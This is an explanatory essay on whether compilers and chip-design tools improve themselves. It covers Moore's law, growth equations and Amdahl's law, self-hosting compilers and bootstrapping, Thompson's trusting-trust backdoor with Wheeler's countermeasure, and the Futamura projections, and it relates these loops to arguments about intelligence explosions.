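# Computers designing computers: what compilers and chip design tools show about self-improvement

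## What does it mean for computers to help build better computers?

People have used computers to build better computers since the 1950s. Programmers use compilers to translate their code into instructions a machine can run, and some of that code is the next version of the compiler itself. Engineers design new chips using software that runs on the previous generation of chips. Both processes are loops in which the product of one round becomes a tool for the next.

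People also cite these loops as precedents in arguments about artificial intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what kinds of growth such a process could produce. Much of that mathematics also applies to older tools, which have been measured for decades and have not set off an explosion.

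### Programs and chips

A processor, the part of a computer that carries out instructions, runs only machine code, which consists of instructions encoded as numbers. Different processors use different codes. In an example from *Machine Code*, a Weber State University page for programming students, one computer represents ADD as 10011111 and another as 000110. Writing machine code is slow and error-prone, so people instead write source code, which is text in a programming language such as C++ or Python, with names and formulas that a person can read.

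Two kinds of program let a computer run source code. A compiler translates the source code into machine code before the program runs. An interpreter reads the source code while the program runs and carries it out one statement at a time, which is much slower. By a rough estimate from Weber State University, a job that takes a compiled program 1 second takes a purely interpreted one about 100 seconds. Interpreters are programs too, and people generally write them in compiled languages, so almost all software depends on a compiler, directly or indirectly.

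In hardware, the basic part is the transistor, an electrically controlled switch with no moving parts. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which computes something like "A and B". Gates combine into circuits that do arithmetic. Intel's *The Transistor, Explained* (2024) gives the example of an adder with fewer than 30 transistors. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them.

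Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) examined how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spread the cost of the package, but past a certain point too many chips came out faulty. The lowest-cost number was about 50 and had been doubling every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The evidence was thin, as Moore had drawn a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975, after looking at newer data, Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

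That second version has held up well. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. The Rubin processor that NVIDIA announced in January 2026 has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That is about 27 doublings in 55 years, or roughly one every two years. (Rubin joins two pieces of silicon in one package, so counting transistors per piece gives one fewer doubling.) Individual designs vary widely around the trend. The ARM 1 of 1985 had 24,800 transistors, according to Cafiero's *Transistors* (2025), about a twelfth of what that rate would predict starting from the 4004.

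### The two loops

The software loop exists because a compiler is itself a program, and an earlier compiler has to translate its source code before anyone can use it. Many compilers translate their own source code. When programmers change such a compiler to produce faster machine code, every program it later translates can run faster, including the compiler itself.

In the hardware loop, engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, simulate, lay out and check chips. The software runs on today's chips and helps produce faster ones, which then run the next version of the software. As early as 1965, Moore suggested that "design automation procedures" might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit "without any special engineering".

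One trip around the software loop can be short, since a computer can recompile a compiler in minutes or hours, though the people who improve it may need months. A trip around the hardware loop takes far longer because it includes manufacturing. Ord calls the length of a trip the generation time and gives examples from AI development that range from seconds, for reworking the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the current method of printing chip patterns. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks AI's loops similarly, with software the quickest and chip production the slowest, since expanding production requires new factories.

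### One-off and compounding gains

A loop of this kind can exist but have little effect. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay by a writer on AI risk, illustrates this with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend hears about compound interest and buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The friend has used earnings to raise earnings, but cumulative earnings now grow by a constant $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. By contrast, if an investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding grows by 4% a year and doubles about every 18 years.

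A one-off gain, like the interest from a single bond, raises performance once but does not speed up later improvements. A compounding gain, like reinvested interest, makes further improvements come faster. One-off gains can still be large and permanent. Yudkowsky counts a compiler that optimises itself as a one-off gain. It becomes faster once, and every later use benefits, but the extra speed does not lead to further improvements in the compiler.

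Yudkowsky proposes testing which kind of loop one has by disturbing it, for example by giving the friend $10,000. If the friend buys $100 of bonds a year no matter what, the windfall makes no lasting difference to the rate of earning. If the friend invests half of any money that comes in, the rate rises at once. Investing 0.1% would also create a loop, but a very weak one.

The same test works for tools. It measures the loop strength, which is how much faster the next improvement arrives when the tool gets better by a given factor. Suppose a team needs 24 months to produce its next chip, then gets computers that are twice as fast, with nothing else changed. If the chip now takes 12 months, the loop strength for a doubling is 2. If it takes 23 months, the loop strength is about 1.04. If it still takes 24 months, the loop strength is exactly 1, which means that the computers may be useful,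 but making them faster doesn't get the next chip finished sooner.

### A growth equation

A single equation covers a wide range of cases:

dS/dt = k·S^p

Here S is performance, dS/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a constant that scales that rate, and the exponent p determines how the rate depends on current performance. Ord says recent models of AI improving AI usually take this form.

The table starts each case at S = 1 and picks k so that the first doubling takes two years. Only p differs.

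| p | Years from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

With p = 0, performance rises by the same amount every year, so growth is linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the times 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … never add up to more than 4 years. On paper, performance passes every finite level before the end of year four. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the previous one, so performance passes every finite level in a limited time for any p above 1. At p = 1.1, this takes about 30 years.

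Ord traces the sequence of 2 years, 1 year and half a year to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined machines taking over the research behind Moore's law, so that each doubling of their speed would halve the wait for the next. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The usual reading is that the equation fits for a while and then some limit takes over. Ord adds a less familiar objection, which is that real loops move in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, performance can grow faster than any exponential but cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however big the steps are. This objection applies fairly strongly to chips because they take time to manufacture.

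The value of p also depends on what S measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the standard rating scale. That scale is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Transistor counts, running times and months of design work may also have different exponents.

The value of p reflects both the help that better tools give and the growing difficulty of the next improvement, since people tend to find the easy ones first. The equation is p = 1 + a − b, where a stands for the help and b for the difficulty. Ord gets an equation of this shape from a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, for the case where machines do all the research. Loop strength depends only on a. It is 2^a, the factor by which the pace rises when the tools double in quality and everything else stays fixed. If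 a is 0.5, the loop is quite strong, at 1.41 per doubling. But if b is 0.7, p is 0.8 and each doubling still takes about 15% longer than the last.

### Why an exponential curve does not prove feedback

Fifty years of exponential growth under Moore's law does not show that computers sped up their own development, because a growing research staff could produce the same curve. Suppose that tools give no help and each researcher adds a fixed amount of performance per year. Performance would grow linearly with a constant staff, but if the staff doubled every two years, the yearly additions would too, and performance would soon follow the same exponential.

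That story is too simple for chips, because the number of researchers grew far more slowly than chip density. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that doubling density took more than 18 times as many researchers when the paper was written as in the early 1970s. Density rose about a millionfold over four decades. Ideas in this field usually improve chips by a percentage, so a method that shrinks every transistor by a tenth makes room for far more extra transistors on a chip that already has a billion than on one with a few thousand. If such ideas arrive at a constant rate, growth is exponential even when a and b are both zero and computers give no help.

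Bloom and colleagues therefore treat the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, the rate of improvement per researcher. For chips, growth stayed near 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. The number of researchers rose enough to make up the difference. Better design tools may still have contributed, since productivity might have fallen faster without them, but showing that they did would require evidence beyond the growth rate.

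### Amdahl's law

Most work on a new compiler or chip includes some tasks that a faster computer speeds up and others that it does not. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made an argument about processors that also applies here. Some engineers hoped for large gains from running many processors in parallel. Amdahl pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in typical runs were housekeeping on data, which apparently had to happen in sequence. Designers might halve that share, but very probably could not cut it by two-thirds. He therefore put the upper limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

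The 1967 paper contains no equations. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern version and note that it "applies broadly". Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and speed up a share f of it by a factor s. That share now takes f/s, the rest still takes 1 − f, and so the whole job speeds up by

1/((1−f) + f/s)

In a 100-week design project, engineers might spend 30 weeks waiting for computers, so f = 0.3. Computers ten times as fast would cut the waiting to 3 weeks and the project to 73, a speed-up of 1.37. Infinitely fast computers would cut the project to 70 weeks, so the most that faster computers alone can achieve is a speed-up of about 1.43.

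| Share f | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | s unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

This caps the strength of a loop that works only by saving time, and it also makes the loop weaken as it runs. In the 100-week project, the first doubling of computer speed raises the pace by 18%, the second by a further 10% and the third by 5%. So a, which the growth equation treats as a constant, actually drifts towards zero.

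The ceiling assumes that the job stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's reasoning to people working with AI, mentions a well-known counterpoint, Gustafson's law (1988). It holds that people with faster machines often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A chip team with a faster simulator may test more designs in the same 100 weeks and end up with a better chip instead of an earlier one. The share f can also change. When software takes over a task that engineers did by hand, f goes up, and a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from 1.43 to 10.

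## What does a compiler gain by compiling itself?

A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it compiles, so it can compile its own source. This is the tightest form of the software loop, because the tool and the product are the same program. Yudkowsky is right that a compiler gains speed from compiling itself only once. But the people who built the first self-hosting compilers mostly said they did it to make the compiler easier to change.

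### The first self-hosting compilers

The idea of a compiler compiling itself is almost as old as the compiler. In a thesis submitted in Zurich in 1951, Böhm described a compiler for an unnamed language and wrote it in that same language, according to The Shape of Code's *The first compiler was implemented in itself* (2017).

The U.S. Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego put self-compilation to practical use with NELIAC, a language and compiler it developed in 1958. Huskey (1962), in *Machine Independence in Compiling*, reports that the NELIAC team always wrote the compiler in NELIAC. This made revisions easy, and the punched cards that held the compiler also served as its up-to-date documentation.

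Meanwhile, artificial intelligence researchers at MIT were building LISP, a language for working with symbols. *The Compiler in LISP*, an anonymous memo from about 1959, describes a compiler written in LISP instead of assembly language (a readable notation for machine code) because changes were easier to make that way, "particularly major ones". A later LISP compiler, by Robert Brayton, was written in assembly language and was apparently harder to maintain. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin replaced it with one written entirely in LISP. Their memo, from about 1962, calls it "the first compiler that has ever compiled itself by being executed interpretively", as quoted in the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family*.

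The last three words of that quotation matter because NELIAC had already been compiling itself for years, though without an interpreter. Even the narrower claim may not hold. In *The First Lisp Compiler*, Olsen points to RUNCIBLE, for which Donald Knuth wrote a translation algorithm in RUNCIBLE itself.

### Where the first compiler comes from

A self-hosting compiler compiles its own source code, so programmers need another tool to compile the first version. They do this by bootstrapping, which means using an earlier or simpler tool to build its replacement.

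Programmers can translate the compiler's source into machine code by hand the first time. Mogensen, in the textbook chapter *Bootstrapping a compiler*, calls writing any non-trivial compiler in machine language "a horrible job", so it helps to keep the handmade part small. One way is to write a compiler for a tiny subset of the language, use that subset to write a compiler for a slightly larger one, and so on. The first Pascal compiler was built this way.

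With an interpreter, programmers don't have to translate the compiler by hand. Hart and Levin already had a LISP interpreter, so they could run their compiler directly from its source. They gave the compiler its own source as input, and it produced a machine-code version of itself. Where no interpreter exists, programmers can write a "quick and dirty" compiler in another language. It can be slow and produce poor code, because it only has to translate the real compiler once. Yallop (2026) points out in *Bootstrapping*, a Cambridge lecture, that the programmers can then throw it away.

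The third route, cross-compilation, uses a compiler that runs on one machine and produces code for another. It is easiest to follow with T-diagrams, a notation that Bratman introduced in 1961. Each compiler is drawn as a capital T. The left end of the crossbar names the language the compiler reads, the right end names the language it produces, and the foot names the language the compiler itself is in. The compiler can run only on a machine that executes the language at the foot, and that machine is drawn beneath the T. The program to be compiled is drawn against the left arm, and the translated program against the right. If the program is itself a compiler, it is also drawn as a T.

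Masterson (1960), in *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC*, describes how the Navy laboratory moved NELIAC from its Countess computer to a CDC 1604. The programmers needed source code for a version of the compiler that generated 1604 instructions. Compiling that source twice on the Countess produced a compiler that ran on the 1604. Each entry in this table represents one T-diagram, with the arms first and the foot last.

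| Run | Goes in at the left | Does the translating | Comes out at the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | NELIAC → 1604, in NELIAC | NELIAC → Countess, in Countess code | NELIAC → 1604, in Countess code |
| 2 | NELIAC → 1604, in NELIAC | NELIAC → 1604, in Countess code | NELIAC → 1604, in 1604 code |

In both runs, the T that comes out has the same arms as the T that went in and differs only in its foot. A compiler's source code determines what it does, so translating that code affects only which machine code does the work, and therefore how fast the compiler runs.

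Earley and Sturgis (1970), in *A Formalism for Translator Interactions*, put this as an equation. Write L(p) for the function that a program p computes when one reads it as a program in language L. A translator from L1 to L2 is then a function f for which

L1(p) = L2(f(p))

for every program p. The translated program computes exactly what the original did. The equation contains nothing about speed, which is why one translator can produce much faster code than another and both can be correct.

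### The three-stage build

GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally goes through this process whenever someone builds it for the machine they are working on. GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains that the build compiles GCC three times, first with the machine's existing compiler, then with the GCC produced by the first compilation, and then with the GCC produced by the second.

Suppose programmers add new optimisations to a compiler's source, and programs compiled by the new version run 3.3 times as fast as the same programs compiled by the old one. (The figure is illustrative.) The three stages might look like this.

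| Compiler | Built by | Time it takes to compile the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | the old compiler | 330 seconds |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | 100 seconds |
| Stage 3 | stage 2 | 100 seconds |

Stage 1 can apply the new optimisations to other programs, but its own machine code is slow because the old compiler produced it. When stage 1 compiles the source, the compiler's own code gets the optimisations for the first time. The result, stage 2, does the same work in 100 seconds. Stage 2 then compiles the source again to produce stage 3, which is bit-for-bit identical to stage 2.

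To see why, write c(s, b) for the result of compiling source s with compiler b:

- stage 1 = c(s, old compiler)
- stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)
- stage 3 = c(s, stage 2)

Stages 1 and 2 are both translations of s, so they compute the same function. In the last two lines, both take s as input, so they produce the same output, and stage 3 equals stage 2. Stage 2 is a fixed point, meaning that further rounds of compiling s would produce the same file.

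*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives the formal version, a theorem by Goerigk. The theorem assumes that the old compiler and the new source are correct, that the new compiler is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input), that every compilation finishes, and that the hardware works.

Determinism matters here because it rules out the one way a compiler's speed could improve the quality of its output. If a compiler searched for better machine code until a time limit ran out, a faster copy would search further and might find better code, so stage 3 could be better than stage 2. The effect would probably fade fast, though. If searching 3.3 times as long made programs 2% faster, the next round would get only 2% more searching, which at the same gain per doubling of search time would make programs only about 0.03% faster.

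GCC has an option to build itself using profiling feedback, a record of which parts of the compiler's code run most often. This can produce a faster compiler from unchanged source. The extra speed comes from the measurements, so compiling the compiler again without new measurements adds nothing.

The LISP compiler shows how large the one-off gain can be. Hart and Levin expected compiled functions to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones. Olsen explains that so large a speedup was possible because the interpreter was not especially efficient. The compiler was itself a set of LISP functions, so compiling itself should have made it faster by a similar factor. Compiling itself again would have brought no further gain because, as Mogensen notes, when an interpreter runs the real compiler, the first output is already as good as that compiler can make it.

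To get below 100 seconds in the GCC-style example, someone has to change the source. An optimisation that makes programs run 1.1 times as fast would cut the time to about 91 seconds after the rebuild, or somewhat more because the optimisation itself takes time to perform. Blair's *Structure of Lisp Compiler* says a later LISP compiler changed because people refined the language, moved the system to new computers, found bugs, and wanted to optimise both the compiler and the code it produced. These are all reasons for people to edit the source, and recompiling it unchanged would not address any of them.

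### What self-hosting is good for

If recompiling helps only once, self-hosting must be justified by other benefits, such as portability. To move NELIAC to a new computer, programmers mainly had to rewrite the parts that generated instructions, and the compiler could then translate the rest of itself. They moved it to the Datatron 220, the CDC 1604 and the IBM 709, among others. Huskey estimated that each move took one person up to six months. Some moves required extra work by hand, such as the one to the Datatron 220, which worked in decimal digits and gave programs no access to individual bits.

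Self-hosting also supplies a demanding test program, because a compiler is large and complicated. By the fixed-point argument, stages 2 and 3 of the GCC build should be identical, so the build can check for errors by comparing them, and nobody has to work out the correct output in advance. According to an older edition of the GCC installation manual, a mismatch normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is a potentially serious bug. Goerigk credited the test to a 1986 book by Niklaus Wirth. The test covers only the language features that the compiler itself uses, so a compiler that mishandles some other feature could still pass.

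Writing a compiler in its own language also tests the language. Tratt (2013), who criticizes the practice in *The bootstrapped compiler and the damage done*, writes that people who do this while still designing the language soon find out which features are missing or unhelpful.

The remaining effect, and the most important for self-improvement, is that the compiler's authors can work faster. Part of the speedup comes from the language, because once a compiler can handle a new feature, its authors can use that feature to write the next version. Huskey and the 1959 LISP memo both report that changes became easier for similar reasons, but neither gives a figure.

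The gain from speed is easier to estimate. Suppose an author rebuilds the compiler 20 times in an eight-hour day and does nothing useful while waiting. At 330 seconds per build, the author waits for 110 of the day's 480 minutes. At 100 seconds per build, the wait falls to 33 minutes, so the same work takes 403 minutes, which is 1.19 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a compiler that took no time would raise this factor only to 1.30.

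The loop has also become weaker. Now that a build takes 100 seconds, doubling the compiler's speed again would speed up the author's work by only about 4%, a loop strength of 1.04. In the growth equation, this means that a, the help that better tools give, is about 0.06. Improvement would speed up only if b, the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, were smaller still. The estimate leaves out Gustafson's point, which here means that an author who waits less may run more tests. But the author would have to run far more builds before compiling speed dominated the work.

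### What passes from one compiler to the next

The fixed-point argument depends on the old compiler being correct. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed what can happen when it isn't.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, begins with a harmless case. In the language C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, a character with the number 11. Suppose a C compiler written in C does not yet support `\v`. Its developers add a rule to the source that turns `\v` into 11, compile it and install the result. They can then rewrite the rule so that it turns `\v` into `\v`. This circular-looking rule works because the installed compiler replaces the second `\v` with 11 when it compiles the rule. The number 11 is now only in the compiler's binary (the machine-code file), not in its source, and each binary puts it into the next. Thompson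 called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson changed the C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a compiler. After building this version once, Thompson could restore the original source. Every compiler built from that source with the altered binary would still contain the backdoor, and reading the source would never reveal it. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried this out on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed, and the altered compiler never left the company. Karger and Schell had already described the idea in 1974 in a security review of the Multics operating system.

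So the same source can have more than one fixed point. The clean source produces a clean binary if the build starts with a clean compiler binary, and an altered binary if it starts with an altered one. Comparing stages 2 and 3 doesn't show which one the build produced, because they match in both cases.

Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, is to start again from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly compiled itself, the procedure has three steps:

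1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler that one has reason to trust.
2. Use the result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new binary with the suspect one, bit for bit.

The binary from step 1 will normally differ from the suspect one, since different compilers produce different machine code. But it is a translation of the same source, so it should behave as that source specifies, and in step 2 it should produce exactly the binary that a clean copy of the suspect compiler would. This is the fixed-point argument with two different starting points. If the binaries match, the suspect one corresponds to its source. To escape detection, an attacker would also have had to corrupt the trusted compiler in a way that affected this test. The defender chooses the trusted compiler, which can be slow and can even generate code for a different kind of processor.

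Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in 1998. Wheeler added a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted LISP compiler. Wheeler recommends checking, before running the test, that one can rebuild the suspect binary by the process that supposedly produced it. He often found that this check failed, because many organisations do not record everything that went into a build.

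A match also does not show whether the source is any good. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added function calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. The method would not typically catch such additions. People still have to inspect the source, but they can do so instead of inspecting the machine code.

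Correctness can also pass from source to binary. Yallop describes CakeML, a project whose compiler comes with a machine-checkable proof that its output behaves as the source specifies. Its developers wrote the system in a logical language and used the verified compiler to turn it into machine code, which gave them a theorem that the machine code behaves according to the original specification. The machine code would also reproduce any mistake in that specification.

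## Can compilers be generated automatically, and does that process feed on itself?

Someone still has to write a self-hosting compiler. In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura, a researcher at Hitachi, described a way to get a compiler without writing one. His method starts with an interpreter, which is easier to write, and uses a tool that specialises programs. Running that tool on itself yields first a compiler and then a program that generates compilers. Repeating the process after that only reproduces the compiler generator.

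### Partial evaluation

Partial evaluation means running a program on the part of its input that is already known, which leaves a specialised program for the rest. The standard example is a program that computes x to the power n:

- power(x, n) = 1 if n is 0
- power(x, n) = power(x, n/2)² if n is even and above 0
- power(x, n) = x · power(x, n − 1) if n is odd

Suppose n is 5 and x is still unknown. All the tests concern n, so a partial evaluator can carry them out at once. Since 5 is odd, the answer is x · power(x, 4). Since 4 is even, power(x, 4) is power(x, 2)², and so on down to n = 0. What remains is

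power5(x) = x · (x²)²

The original program needs five calls, nine tests on n, four calculations of a new n and four multiplications, while the specialised one needs only three multiplications. If x were 5 and n unknown, partial evaluation would achieve almost nothing, because n controls every step.

Specialising takes time too, so it saves time overall only if the specialised program runs often enough. Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, a revised reprint of the 1971 paper, gives the condition for a small formula: the number of runs must exceed the time spent specialising divided by the time saved per run. If specialising takes one second and saves a millisecond per run, it breaks even after 1,000 runs.

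### The three projections

Write p(a, b) for the output of program p on inputs a and b. Programs are text, so they can themselves be inputs. Let spec be a partial evaluator, or specialiser. It takes a program p and an early input a, and produces a program r that needs only the late input b:

if r = spec(p, a), then r(b) = p(a, b) for every b

An interpreter, int, has two inputs, a source program and the data for that program. The source program comes early and the data come late. Specialising the interpreter to the source program is the first Futamura projection:

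target = spec(int, source)

target(data) = int(source, data)

The new program does what the source program does, but it is in the specialiser's output language, usually the language of the interpreter, so spec has compiled the source program. Reading each statement and identifying its type depends only on the source program, and spec does this once instead of on every run.

Someone with many programs to compile would run spec on the same interpreter again and again. Now the interpreter comes early and the source program late, so it makes sense to specialise spec itself. This is the second projection:

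compiler = spec(spec, int)

compiler(source) = spec(int, source) = target

Someone who designs many languages would repeat this for many interpreters. In that case spec comes early and the interpreter late, which gives the third projection:

cogen = spec(spec, spec)

cogen(int) = spec(spec, int) = compiler

The result, cogen, is a compiler generator that takes an interpreter as input and outputs a compiler. The last two projections work only if spec is written in a language that it can specialise.

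Futamura's paper contains the first two equations and calls the method "still in the conceptual stage". *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?* (Glück, 2009) credits Futamura and Valentin Turchin with independently discovering that self-application could also produce compiler generators.

### Why the fourth step goes nowhere

Each projection specialises the program in the previous equation to its early input. Doing this once more to spec(spec, spec) gives spec(spec, spec) again, which is cogen. Running cogen on spec gives the same thing:

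cogen(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = cogen

This is a fixed point, like the one a compiler reaches when it compiles itself. Glück proves that every compiler generator produced by the third projection has this property, however good or bad the specialiser is.

The step becomes useful if someone supplies a different specialiser. Suppose a team has a compiler generator made from an old specialiser and then writes a better specialiser. The team gives the new specialiser to the old generator, then to the generator this produces, and so on. The table shows which specialiser's methods shape the code at each level.

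| Rounds | Compiled programs | Compilers | The compiler generator itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | old | old | old |
| 1 | new | old | old |
| 2 | new | new | old |
| 3 | new | new | new |
| 4 | new | new | new |

Glück finds that the quality of a compiler generator depends only on the last three specialisers used to build it, and that the series "stagnates" when nobody supplies new ones. A better specialiser therefore improves each level once, moving up one level per round, and then the gains stop until people write another.

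Using different specialisers works in practice. In *An experiment with the fourth Futamura projection*, Glück used an existing partial evaluator, Unmix, to turn two partial evaluators for a small flowchart language into two new compiler generators.

### Getting self-application to work

The equations guarantee that the generated programs are correct, but not that they are useful. A specialiser could satisfy the definition by simply bundling p with its early input, to be run once the rest arrives, but this would save no time. A "compiled" program would then be the interpreter with the source program attached, and a "compiler" would be the specialiser with an interpreter attached.

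In *The Genesis of Mix* (2024), Sestoft and Søndergaard describe how they and Neil Jones, at the University of Copenhagen, built the first specialiser to generate non-trivial compilers by self-application. They started in late 1983, and Jones hoped to have it working for a conference in mid-January, but it took much longer. Their section on the first half of 1984 is headed "Frustration", and *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) dates the first full realisation of the projections to 1985.

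Function calls caused most of the trouble. A specialiser can either unfold a call, replacing it with the function's body and continuing from there, or leave the call in the specialised program. Unfolding too little leaves nearly all the work until the specialised program runs, while unfolding too much makes that program enormous or prevents the specialiser from ever finishing. Early versions of mix had all of these problems.

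A specialiser might never finish, even when the original program would. For example, a loop might add 1 to a counter until some condition on the late input holds. The counter's starting value, 0, is known early, but the stopping condition is not, so the specialiser can produce a version of the loop body for counter 0, another for counter 1, and so on forever. Futamura's algorithm keeps a list of the cases it has already handled and jumps back when one recurs. This is enough for many loops in an interpreted program, but not for a counter that takes a new value every time.

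Self-application was also difficult because early versions of the specialiser decided how to handle each operation during specialisation, by checking which values were available. In spec(spec, int), the source program is not yet available, so any decision that depends on it is left to the generated compiler. That compiler is therefore full of tests and may be no better than the general specialiser.

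The solution was to mark every operation in advance as early or late. In the power example with n early, the tests on n and the calculations of a new n are marked early, and the multiplications are marked late. The marks depend on which inputs come early but not on their values, so they are available when spec specialises itself. Spec's checks on whether an operation is early or late can then disappear from the generated compiler. The Copenhagen group later automated the marking, which is now called binding-time analysis.

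### How much there is to gain

The first projection removes the cost of interpretation. To test whether a specialiser removes all of it, one can use a self-interpreter, an interpreter for a language written in that same language. Specialise it to a program p:

p′ = spec(self-interpreter, p)

Both p and p′ are written in the same language and compute the same function, so their running times can be compared directly. If p′ is at least as fast as p for every program and every input, the specialiser has removed a whole layer of interpretation. This property is called Jones optimality.

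Several specialisers pass with ordinary self-interpreters, and the p′ they produce is just p with renamed variables and some reordering. (It is possible to cheat, since a specialiser could recognise the self-interpreter and return p unchanged.)

Specialisation yields no further gain once it has removed all of an interpreter's overhead. A program often takes about 10 times as long to run through a simple interpreter as it would on its own, so removing the interpreter makes it about 10 times as fast. Running a second interpreter on top of the first might make the program 100 times as slow. Specialisation could recover the whole factor of 100, but the extra gain would only undo the slowdown from adding the second interpreter.

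The speedup depends on the program. C-Mix, a specialiser for a subset of the language C, made one interpreter 6.8 times as fast on a program that computes primes, and 20.3 times as fast on a program made almost entirely of jumps, which the specialiser can follow in advance.

There is also a proof that the speedup from simple specialisers cannot keep growing with the late input. If specialising finishes after K steps, the original program can never take K or more early steps in a row between two late ones, because the specialiser would have had to carry them all out. So the speedup is at most K, however much late input the program processes. Such a specialiser can speed up an algorithm by a constant factor, but it does not find a better one.

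Even so, generated compilers need not be worse than handwritten ones. For every translator, there is an interpreter from which a suitable Jones-optimal specialiser can produce target programs at least as fast as the translator's. But someone has to write that interpreter, and may have to put into it the cleverness that would have gone into the compiler.

### Three tenfold gains are not a thousandfold gain

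Tenfold speedups were common in the Copenhagen experiments, but they apply to different jobs, so they don't multiply. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) suggests instead that if each projection brings a tenfold speedup, all three together bring a speedup of 1,000, which would look a lot like a process feeding on itself.

| Job | Slower way | Faster way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a program | int(source, data) | target(data) |
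| Compile a program | spec(int, source) | compiler(source) |
| Make a compiler | spec(spec, int) | cogen(int) |

Suppose a program takes 10 seconds when interpreted and 1 second when compiled, and that compiling it takes 5 seconds with spec and 0.5 seconds with the generated compiler. Interpreting the program 100 times takes 1,000 seconds. Compiling it once and running it 100 times takes 105 seconds with spec and 100.5 with the generated compiler, so the second tenfold gain, in compilation speed, saves 4.5 seconds. The third gain only shortens the time it takes to generate the compiler, which is done once per interpreter. The total speedup never exceeds 10, however many times the program runs.

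The equations also show that cogen(int) and spec(spec, int) are the same compiler, so producing it more quickly does not make it better.

Making cogen by running cogen on spec was faster than computing spec(spec, spec), but the gain varied by specialiser. According to figures that Glück collected, it was 8.3 times as fast for FCL-mix but only about 1.6 times as fast for mix.

Automatic generation saves human work, since people can write an interpreter instead of a compiler. That could speed up the development of new languages. It would speed up the development of specialisers only to the extent that writing compilers was slowing it down, and other kinds of problems delayed mix.

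### From theory to production

Self-application never became the normal way to make compilers. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016) lists partial evaluators that can perform all three projections but describes them as impractical, partly because of their performance. Glück reports that by 2009 specialists were mostly writing compiler generators by hand. The first projection, which needs no self-application, has been more successful.

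*Practical Partial Evaluation for High-Performance Dynamic Language Runtimes* (Würthinger, Wimmer and colleagues, 2017) describes the approach behind Truffle, a framework for writing interpreters, and GraalVM, the compiler system that works with it. Language developers write an interpreter in Java, and the system derives machine code from it while the program runs. As far as Würthinger and colleagues knew, no earlier high-performance language implementation had used the first Futamura projection.

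Simple partial evaluation would have failed here because a single operation in a language like JavaScript can do many different things. A plus sign can add two numbers, join two pieces of text, or trigger a complicated series of conversions. The specialiser could include code for every possibility at every plus sign, which would make the program enormous, or call a general-purpose routine each time, which would make it slow.

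So the interpreter records what happens as the program runs. If a particular minus sign has only ever been applied to numbers, the system compiles only the numerical case, plus a check that the inputs are numbers. When the check fails, the system discards the compiled code, returns to the interpreter, updates the record and later compiles a more general version. In effect, the system gets extra early input by observing the running program.

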